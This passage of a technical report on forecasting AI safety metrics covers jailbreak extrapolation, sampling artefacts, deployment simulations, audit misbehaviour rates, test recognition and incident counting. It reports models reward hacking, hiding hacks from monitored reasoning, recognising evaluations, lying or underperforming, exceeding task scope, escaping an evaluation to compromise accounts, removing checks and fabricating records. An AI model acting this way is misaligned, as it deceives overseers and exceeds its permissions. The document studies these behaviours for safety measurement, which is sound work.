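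S(k) = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b) = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · [Γ(b + k) / Γ(a + b + k)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large k, the last ratio is close to k^(−a), and therefore

S(k) ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · k^(−a)

Intuitively, after k attempts, nearly all the prompts without a failure have p below about 1/k. Under a beta distribution, the share of prompts below 1/k is proportional to (1/k)^a. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the distribution of p behaves like a power of p near zero.

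The next table compares two sets of prompts, both with an average failure probability of one third. In one set all the prompts are identical. In the other, p follows a beta distribution with a = 0.5 and b = 1.

| Attempts per prompt | No failure yet, identical prompts | No failure yet, mixed prompts | Chance that a remaining mixed prompt fails next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 20% |
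| 10 | 1.7% | 27% | 4.3% |
| 100 | practically none | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 2.8% | 0.05% |

The prompts don't change between attempts, but the weak ones fail early, leaving the resistant ones. The last column on its own could therefore make the safeguard seem to get stronger with each attempt.

The power law doesn't always hold either. When researchers repeatedly tried to get past the safeguards of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, every prompt produced a failure within the permitted number of attempts. There was no group of very resistant prompts, and the share of prompts that had not yet produced a failure shrank faster than any power law. An analyst who assumed a power law would have overestimated how long the safeguards would hold.

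### The false floor

A prompt that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of showing no failures in 100 attempts, in which case the analyst records its failure rate as zero. The predicted chance of no failures in k attempts is then (1 − 0)^k, which is 1 for every k. The forecast therefore treats that prompt as permanently safe, and the curve seems to level off at the share of prompts recorded as zero.

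For the mixed prompts in the table, 100 attempts would put this floor at 8.8%. But the true share of prompts without a failure falls to 2.8% after 1,000 attempts and 0.9% after 10,000. A developer who trusted the floor would believe almost a tenth of the prompts were safe, however often people tried them.

Sampling more deeply exposes a false floor. With 1,000 attempts per prompt, the floor in this example falls to 2.8%, whereas a floor made up of prompts that never fail would not move. A few attempts often miss even fairly common failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with five responses per prompt, and a prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five. Because sampling every prompt more deeply would require many more responses, the study tries to predict which prompts need it from their wording and similarity.

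A fair comparison between models uses the same number of attempts per prompt. If a company tests its old model 100 times per prompt and its new one 1,000 times, the new model will seem safe on fewer prompts even if the two are equally robust.

Statistical methods can partly correct for limited sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues treat a recorded zero as a rate too low to measure. They count the prompts with such rates and choose a distribution that puts the same share of prompts in that range. In simulated data, this estimated the exponent of the power law with about a tenth of the error of a line fitted directly to the curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises their binning of the rates as biased and instead fits a beta distribution to the raw counts of successes and attempts. Both methods still have to assume how the distribution continues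 below the measurable range, because a limited sample can't reliably distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that fails once in a billion attempts.

The limit also affects the extreme-value method, because a prompt with no recorded failures has no usable score. When Jones and colleagues estimated probabilities by repeated sampling, they normally took 100 responses per prompt, but they raised this to 500 for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced any failure after 100 responses each.

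### Making rare failures easier to observe

A developer can make failures more common in the test and then correct for this, instead of extrapolating. Angell and colleagues sample from altered, less safe versions of a model and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They report that this matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model, but repeatedly shifts the sampling effort to unfinished responses that seem to be heading towards a failure.

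In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) split a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate how often a model produces an extremely long response, they first find the length that 10% of responses exceed, then search among similar prompts for the length that 10% of those exceed, and so on. If three such steps lead to a group in which 20% of responses pass the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

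Researchers using these methods must define precisely which prompts the probability applies to. Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts mathematically, and the probability changes substantially with the generator. They therefore present their results as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as failure rates among real users. Schwarzer and Niekum also object that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous.

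### Forecasts against deployment data

The most informative test on real users so far comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information and had the new model write the next response. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team fixed its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the deployment data used to check them.

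Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

The large errors came mainly from differences between the test software and the real product, rather than from changes in users. They remained when Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Without the software differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Older conversations also made the forecasts worse. With WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error over three models was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent conversations.

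Overall, the simulation did about as well as simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption gave a better forecast in 9 of the 20 categories and a slightly better average score. The simulation was more useful for rates that changed by at least half, where its forecast was closer in 8 of 11 cases.

The same graders produced both the forecasts and the later measurements, so the agreement between them doesn't show that the graders were right. Grader errors matter more as failures get rarer. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would report about 10 failures per 100,000 even for a model that never fails, and several of the measured rates were below that.

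Every forecast concerned a behaviour common enough to appear in the sample, so this was a test of counting rather than tail extrapolation. For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues could rule out only those that occur more than about once in 35,000 responses. They calculated this limit from a sample of about 700,000, assuming their audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour just below the limit could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion responses. They note that a catastrophic failure with a rate of one in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

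Extreme-value forecasts are meant for extrapolations as long as from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses, a millionfold increase, but published tests of them stop far short of that. The longest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues tried was 5,000-fold, from 100 test prompts to 500,000 uses. They also kept the model and the source of the prompts the same. In a real deployment, developers update the model and its instructions, and people who want it to fail adapt their prompts to what works.

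## Trends in safety measures from one model to the next

Finding a safety trend requires comparing several models, but developers usually change both the safeguards and the tests from one model to the next. Most published safety trends use one of four metrics: the effort needed to break a safeguard, misbehaviour rates in developers' audits, incident counts, and scores on safety benchmarks.

### The effort it takes to break a safeguard

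A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of such requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer questions about biological misuse and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

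If effort kept rising 40-fold every six months, it would double every 34 days. After another year, it would grow from 7 hours to about 11,000, or more than five years of full-time work. However, this trend is based on only two systems and one successful attack on each, and AISI warns against using its report as a forecast.

Luck also affects how long a search takes. Suppose that each figure came from a single search, and that the expert was equally likely to succeed in any minute. In 95% of cases, the ratio of two such times would be within a factor of 39 of the true ratio, so an observed ratio of 40 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600. Averaging five independent searches on each system would reduce the factor from 39 to 3.7. Part of the gap also reflects what other people had published by the day of the test, because the first attack used a vulnerability that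 was already public, while the second required the expert to invent something new.

This trend's biggest weakness is that it depends on which systems are included. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. It also found that the same model could be much easier to break on subjects other than biology. AISI thinks a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much work the company puts into it. The trend can therefore rise steeply for the best-defended systems but stay flat for others from the same months.

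A newer comparison found an even wider gap between models on the market at the same time. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, built from more than 60 published techniques, against each of four models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost of finding one on either model above $14,200. The gap between the weakest and strongest models is at least 245-fold, six times the difference AISI found over six months. A chart that takes its early points from one company and its later points from another may therefore show a difference between companies rather than a change over time.

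The $14,200 is only a lower limit. Like the limits from clean tests, it would change if a longer search also found nothing, even with identical safeguards.

### Misbehaviour rates in developers' audits

Developers publish misbehaviour rates in their system cards, but the series are short. Anthropic first included a detailed alignment assessment, a broad search for misaligned behaviour, with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The table below compares two later models with earlier ones. The Anthropic figures come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The OpenAI figures come from *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, a Financial Express article on the system card for GPT-6 Astra and on AISI's tests of that model.

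| What the test counted | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| | **Claude Opus 4.6** | **Claude Mythos Preview** |
| Cheating on impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Cheating on impossible tasks on a computer screen | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |
| | **GPT-5.6 Sol** | **GPT-6 Astra** |
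| Completing a simulated cyberattack outside the permitted scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Altering its written reasoning when told to | 16.1% | 60.9% |

Some of these changes may be noise. All four coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 attempts each. If so, the fall from 45.0% to 37.5% is a difference of three attempts, which chance could easily produce. The fall from 31.6% to 3.8% would be hard to get by chance even with so few attempts, but how large it is depends on the wording of the prompt. On the same computer-screen tasks, cheating fell by 88% from one model to the next when the prompt told the models not to cheat, and by 45% when it didn't. The gap is partly because Opus 4.6 cheated more often when told not to.

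Whether misbehaviour rose or fell between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra depends on the kind measured. Astra's rate of out-of-scope attacks in AISI's test was more than four times Sol's, but it produced about half as many flags for serious misalignment in OpenAI's simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra's attack rate also fell substantially when AISI's testers told it that anything they had not listed was out of scope.

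The test sets change too. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, had fewer test runs and completed none of the simulated attacks, compared with 6.3% and then 29.2% for later models. If GPT-5.5 had 20 runs, a true completion rate of 6.3% would still give it a 27% chance of completing no attacks, so the rise from 0% to 6.3% could easily be an artefact.

A developer can choose a flattering baseline even when the tests stay the same. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi criticises Google for comparing its new model sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that the new model always came out ahead. Publishing both comparisons for every measure would show whether the new model beats both older ones.

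### When models recognise the test

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained two models to follow written rules against covert actions such as lying or deliberately underperforming. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions fell about thirtyfold across more than 180 test environments, from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often reasoned that they were probably in a test, and the training made them do so more explicitly. Covert actions rose again when the researchers removed this reasoning and fell when they added it. So part of the fall came from recognising the test, and may not carry over to ordinary use.

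Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real use of Codex, the company's coding tool. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models wrote that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

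Hsu and Arnesen propose that models try to do what they think the test rewards, and sometimes guess wrong. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly inferred the test's purpose, but in only 22.8% of those in which they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, and so had a reason to ignore the warnings. Suppose one model makes that mistake in half its attempts and its successor in only 20%, and both guess right in the rest. The overall success rate then rises from 42% to 54%, although the successor is no more willing to respect a warning. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and the study covered only six models, but it shows that an analyst can't correct for test recognition by assuming that it always raises a model's score.

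The error is also unlikely to stay constant from one model to the next. Infobae reports OpenAI's view that each generation recognises tests more easily, by noticing inconsistent tool responses or obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular action. Researchers cannot correct for this simply by subtracting the cases in which a model mentions the test. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that its models may recognise evaluations more often than its researchers can detect.

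### The hidden shortcuts in Google's training run

Google's account of Gemini 4 Argon, which it released in October 2026, has an unusually clear example of a safety metric that improved while reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring, got worse. The example comes from a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning by letting it affect the reward. The run wasn't part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Argon itself.

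*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone tracking only the hacking-related terms would therefore have seen a large improvement.

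If the 26% is taken as the rise in the number of hacks, these figures give a rough picture of what happened, with 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All reward hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| Hacking-related terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

Silent hacks became about four times as common, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only a tenth. The 61% fall therefore came mostly from the model using fewer of the telltale words, not from fewer hacks. If we extended the trend in those words to a second run of the same length, we would predict a total fall of 85%, even though hacking might still be rising.

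In a comparable Google run, the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and the hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused their decline in the first run. One small run and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. The direction of the effect is less surprising, because OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already found that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent.

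Ignoring false alarms, the general rule is

recorded rate = true rate × share detected

A recorded rate can fall by half because the true rate halves, or because the share of cases detected falls from 80% to 40%. Either could explain why the number of flags halved for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor can still catch misbehaviour from a model's actions, so the true rate may have halved. OpenAI could test this by planting known cases of misbehaviour among the 54,000 tasks and counting how many the monitor catches for each model.

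### Counting incidents

Incident databases record harm outside the laboratory, so they avoid the problem of artificial tests. But their counts depend on how many people use AI and how much of the harm people report. The usual source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on news reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The International AI Safety Report (2026) also describes a rise in incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings).

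The recorded count is roughly a product:

incidents recorded = amount of use × harm per use × share reported

If use grew by 30% in a year and the share of incidents that get reported grew by 20%, the count of reported incidents would grow by 56% (1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56) with no change in harm per use. Use may have grown much faster than that. According to the International AI Safety Report, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and people took up AI faster than the personal computer. If use doubled while reported incidents rose by 56%, and the share reported stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22%.

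The number of users isn't always the right denominator. One person can now leave several agents running all day, so accidents caused by agents are better measured per task or per hour of operation. For deepfake fraud, a government may care more about the number of victims per million people than the rate per image, because total harm can grow even as each use becomes safer.

The reported share is harder to measure, but epidemiologists can estimate it with a method that ecologists also use to count animals. The method uses the overlap between two independent lists to estimate how many cases both missed. If one database has 200 incidents, another has 150 and 60 appear in both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 60 = 500. If a year later the lists have 300 and 225 incidents, with 135 in common, the estimated total is again 500, although both lists have grown by half. The method underestimates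 the total if both databases draw on the same newspapers, because famous incidents then appear in both and obscure ones in neither, which makes the overlap too large.

Late reports cause the opposite error at the end of the series. If only 70% of the latest year's incidents have reached the database when an analyst counts them, a constant number of incidents will appear to have fallen by 30%. The analyst can avoid this by applying the same reporting cutoff to every year, for example by counting only reports that arrived within six months.

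There is also no natural unit for counting incidents. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised external accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This could count as one incident or a dozen. The count also depends on how hard companies look. According to Infobae, OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures, and they have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their work and fabricating records. Using more computing power could turn up more of these cases even if the models behaved as before.

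### Safety scores that follow capability

Scores on some safety benchmarks rise with every new model because a more capable model does better on nearly any test. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined the scores of dozens of models on ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with it. Several popular safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and of moral knowledge, correlated strongly. A company could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. Scores on tests of other behaviour, such as whether a model acts unethically in a text game, didn't rise with capability in the same way.

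To check whether a safety score adds information beyond capability, an analyst can compare it with the score that capability alone would predict. Suppose that across many models, a safety score rises by 0.8 points for every point of capability. If a new model gains 30 points of capability, the expected safety gain is 24 points. If it gains 35 points of safety instead, the extra 11 need another explanation, such as better safety training.

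A gain on a safety benchmark can be valuable even if scores correlate strongly with capability. A model that knows more may give fewer false medical answers, which makes its users safer whatever the cause. For forecasting, however, such a benchmark mostly repeats the capability trend and provides little separate evidence about whether safeguards are keeping up.

By contrast, AISI found that resistance to attack was only weakly related to capability. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well they withstood attacks collected in a public competition run with the security company Gray Swan. GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). That makes robustness a more informative safety metric, but nobody can forecast it by extending a capability trend. AISI notes that a more capable model may in some cases be easier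 to attack, for example when it can decode a message that its weaker monitoring model can't.

### The reversal at GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of its safety standard, according to Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. It reported its actions less accurately and sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission. A forecaster might have expected further improvement, since flags had halved with GPT-6 Astra.

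OpenAI did not name the two evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell whether they belong to the same series as the earlier flags. One change may have affected two metrics in opposite directions. Digital Trends reports that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task. A more persistent agent completes more work, but may also push on when it should stop and ask. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that balancing the two was still difficult. In September, OpenAI had not established the cause and planned to investigate it.

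The choice of which models to release also affects the public record. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached users, so a chart of released models skips from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Suppose that a company's new models have misbehaviour rates spread evenly between 2% and 10%, and that it releases only those below 6%. The released models average 4%. If the company tightens the limit to 3%, they average 2.5%, although it has become no better at training safe models. Its users are safer, but the decline doesn't help predict how the next model in training will behave. If the company can no longer produce models below its limit, the public chart will gain no new points instead of showing a rise.

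### Why safety trends are harder to extend

Developers act on safety metrics, in release decisions and elsewhere, so each measurement can change the next. A safeguard metric may jump when a company adds a new monitoring layer and fall when attackers find a way around it. If developers respond to every rise in misbehaviour with more safety training, the rate may stay near an acceptable level for years, much as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. That steady rate is very little evidence of how often models would misbehave if the safety training failed.

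Developers aim for high capability scores as well, and they can train too closely to a benchmark. But capability usually grows with computing power, data and better methods, which build up from one model to the next, while safeguard strength depends more on decisions that a company can reverse in a week. Safety tests also provide weaker evidence than capability tests. A model that solves a hard task without cheating has shown that it can solve it, but good behaviour in a test doesn't show that a model will behave well elsewhere. This difference would be smaller if models underperformed on purpose in capability tests. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests and found no model reasoning about deliberately underperforming, although its monitor could have missed some cases.

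Keeping the test fixed removes some of the artefacts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs the same questions on many models, including 54 on chemical and biological misuse, and keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. In November, a single attempt at a chemical-weapons jailbreak succeeded 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon. The reports on the two models appeared one day apart, so the fourfold difference is another reason to plot each company separately. Even a fixed test becomes less reliable over time, because developers patch the attacks it contains and newer models may recognise its scenarios.

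When a test has to change, running the new version on old models keeps results comparable across models. Suppose the old model misbehaved in 10% of cases on the old test, and its successor misbehaves in 12% on a harder one. The rate seems to have risen by a fifth. But if the old model misbehaves in 20% of cases on the harder test, the rate on that test has fallen by 40%.

Such re-testing can also reveal problems that nobody had looked for. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at controlling its written reasoning, better than any model available in October, but that the benchmark for this skill didn't exist when Google released the model. Scores for three successive OpenAI models rose from 1.7% to 16.1% to 60.9%, which looks like a steady trend towards less trustworthy reasoning. However, an older Google model also scored high, which suggests that the skill doesn't simply increase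 with release date across the industry.

Re-testing old models works less well for safeguards outside the model, such as filters and monitors. A company may have replaced these since release, or withdrawn the model altogether, so testers can't always recreate the original protection. It would help if developers saved copies of the whole system and let outsiders use them.

Exposure-adjusted rates, such as incidents per million tasks, correct for growth in use, but not for changes in reporting, misbehaviour that monitors miss, or models recognising that they are being tested. To correct for test recognition, researchers need comparisons with real use, like Hsu and Arnesen's, repeated for each new model because the gap between tests and real use can change. They also need to check what the model did as well as what it wrote. In Google's training run, checking both revealed that reward hacking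 had increased.

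## Backtests, simulated data and false alarms

An analyst can test a fitted curve without waiting for new AI models, either by fitting it to the earlier data and seeing how well it predicts the later data, or by generating artificial data with a known pace of progress and seeing whether the analysis recovers that pace. Both tests are stricter than checking how closely a curve passes through the points used to fit it, because a more flexible curve almost always passes closer to those points.

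*Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that fitting separate lines before and after a breakpoint never increases the sum of squared errors, because the two lines can always reproduce a single line by taking the same slope and level. It also proves that, given enough data, the usual test for a break will almost certainly be significant if the true trend bends smoothly and has no break. A significant result is therefore evidence against a single straight line, but it doesn't show that anything changed on a particular date.

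### Hiding the later data

The inputs of an expanding-window test are a series of dated scores and a list of candidate curves. The output is an average prediction error for each curve. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Fit each curve to the earliest few models.
2. Predict the scores of later models and record the errors.
3. Add the next model to the data, refit the curves and predict again.
4. Repeat until the data run out, then average the errors of each curve.

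Epoch AI applied this test to four capability metrics in April 2026. The mathematics index uses item response theory to combine several sets of problems. WeirdML V2 is the coding test that allows few attempts and no outside tools.

| Metric | Data in the first fit end in | Acceleration since 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Yes |
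| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | No sign of one |

Epoch AI compared eight curves, where y is the score, t is the time in years since the first data point and the other letters are constants to estimate:

| Curve | Formula for y | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump and change slope |
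| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | Can change slope once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by equal amounts |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | Rises by equal percentages |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

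A program chose between one line and two for the piecewise fit, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Because y is the logarithm of METR's horizon, a single line means that the horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means that its doubling time shrinks exponentially.

Epoch AI measured the errors over five forecast horizons, from the next model alone to all models within a year. It chose in advance to judge the curves by their error over six months. That error is a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight. If a curve misses three models by 1, 2 and 5 points, its error is about 3.2 points, while its average miss is about 2.7.

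It also repeated the comparison with four ways of selecting the data. One kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by carrying the best score forward until the next record and the other by drawing a straight line between records. Daily values guard against giving a year more influence on the fit because a company published more small updates that year.

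Epoch AI tested whether the winning curve ranked first only because of one model by removing each data point in turn and ranking the curves again. For daily data, it removed a continuous tenth of the series at a time. It counted any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best. With 20 data points or fewer, a curve can meet that threshold by beating the original winner in a single trial.

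Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three metrics that accelerated. The line for reasoning models was two to three times steeper, and there was a one-off jump when those models arrived. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on each metric. On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best, perhaps because developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at work under such tight restrictions.

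The reasoning split had an advantage that a real forecaster would have lacked. In June 2024 nobody outside the companies could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI did not release the first one until that September. Epoch AI put this curve on its list in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had mattered. Although each fit used only the earlier scores, the people who chose the curves already knew the later ones. The accelerating curves without a separate reasoning category are less open to this objection, so their good results are better evidence that progress sped up.

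Such a test also provides less independent evidence than the number of predictions suggests. Only four complete, non-overlapping six-month periods fit between January 2024, the earliest cutoff, and April 2026. A model released in 2025 is used repeatedly as a prediction target, so one unusual model can affect many of the errors. Success over six months is also weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for several years ahead, where a quadratic and a hyperbola that had predicted equally well can differ without limit.

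The shape of the curve also affects the apparent date of a change. In an earlier analysis with a single breakpoint, Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI later estimated the pace since September 2024 at 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

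The early date may come from forcing the two fitted lines to meet. If scores jump in September and then rise by 14 points a year instead of 6, the new line crosses the old one before September when extended backwards. A jump of 3.3 points puts the crossing about five months earlier, in April, because 3.3 / (14 − 6) is 0.41 years. An analyst who took April as the date of the change would look for its cause in the wrong months.

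### Planting an acceleration

Nobody knows the true pace of AI progress, so real data can't show how often a method gets it wrong. Simulated data can. When Ho and colleagues introduced the framework behind the ECI, they also tested whether it would notice if progress suddenly doubled. They started with an invented history of AI:

1. The ability of new models rises by about 0.55 units a year, as in the real data, until the start of 2027. After that it rises twice as fast.
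2. About 600 models appear at random dates over ten years, with some random scatter around the trend.
3. The difficulty of 30 benchmarks keeps rising at the original pace.
4. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and scores outside the range from 5% to 95% are discarded.

The framework had to estimate the abilities from the scores alone. Ho and colleagues then fitted two lines to the record-setting models, using a program to choose the breakpoint, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes exceeded a threshold. In their main example, they detected the acceleration about three months after the rate of progress doubled.

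Noise affected the detection delay most. Increasing it eightfold, from the lowest level to the highest, made detection take 4.1 times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model took part in the acceleration than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference. A quadrupling of the pace took nearly as long to detect as a doubling.

Three months may be optimistic for real data. In the example settings, the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or about one month of progress. METR's usual error of a factor of two in either direction corresponds to a standard deviation of about two months at a doubling time of 131 days. The formula in the appendix adds scatter only to models from before the break. If the program did the same, the models after it would lie exactly on their new line, and the change would be too easy to find.

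Ho and colleagues also ran the detector on simulated histories in which nothing changed. It reported an acceleration in 38% of them on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data.

### Why both rates matter

A quick detector is worthless if it also goes off when nothing has happened. One that always reports an acceleration would catch every real one immediately. Suppose that progress really doubles in 20 of 100 periods, and that a detector catches 18 of those 20 (both figures are invented). The false alarm rate then determines what an alarm means:

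| False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| 14% | 18 | 11 | 62% |
| 38% | 18 | 30 | 37% |
| 54% | 18 | 43 | 29% |

At the average rate Ho and colleagues found, most alarms in this example would be false. They recommend using their detector alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for a closer look. Requiring a second alarm from new, independent data would cut the false alarm rate from 38% to 14%, but would also miss more real accelerations and delay the warning.

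Raising the threshold involves the same trade-off. In the real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The slope ratio was 1.95, just below their threshold of 2, so the detector would have reported nothing. But if the threshold was also 2 in the simulations without a change, at least 38% of those histories, on average, had a ratio as high as the real one, so the ratio alone is weak evidence that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's later predictions of hidden data are stronger evidence.

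*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) calculates how much data an ideal detector would need to find self-reinforcing growth. In its model, improvements arrive at random, and each one raises the rate at which the next arrive. If ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of that rate, the number of improvements that the analyst must observe is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

For error rates of 5%, z is 1.645. The factor of 12 comes from holding both false alarms and missed accelerations to 5%. If each improvement makes the next arrive about 10% faster, the analyst needs about 15 improvements to detect the acceleration, or about 69 if the effect is 1%.

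These are minimum figures, because the formula assumes that the analyst already knows the original rate and the exact size of the effect. Estimating the original rate from the same data raises the requirement by another 60%, to about 24 and 109. By comparison, Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to METR's data on 15 leading models spanning almost seven years. An analyst can detect strong feedback in a series of that length but would probably miss feedback of 1% per step, even though it compounds over time.

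### Rising variance as a warning

Some researchers look for instability in the fluctuations around a trend instead of in the trend itself. The idea comes from the study of tipping points, where a slow change eventually makes a system switch abruptly to another state. As the system nears a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Each month's value then resembles the previous month's more closely, which raises the autocorrelation. Disturbances also pile up before they fade, which raises the variance.

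A simple model gives exact formulas. If a quantity returns to its resting level at a rate α while random disturbances of strength σ push it away, then

variance = σ² / 2α, and autocorrelation = e^(−αΔt)

where Δt is the time between measurements. As α falls to zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, applied these formulas to the system of currents that carries warm water to the North Atlantic. Direct, continuous measurements go back only to 2004, so they used monthly sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 instead. They took a 50-year window of the data, removed its linear trend, calculated the variance and autocorrelation, then moved the window forward and repeated the calculation. Dating each window by its middle year, they found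 that both indicators had risen above their normal range by about 1970.

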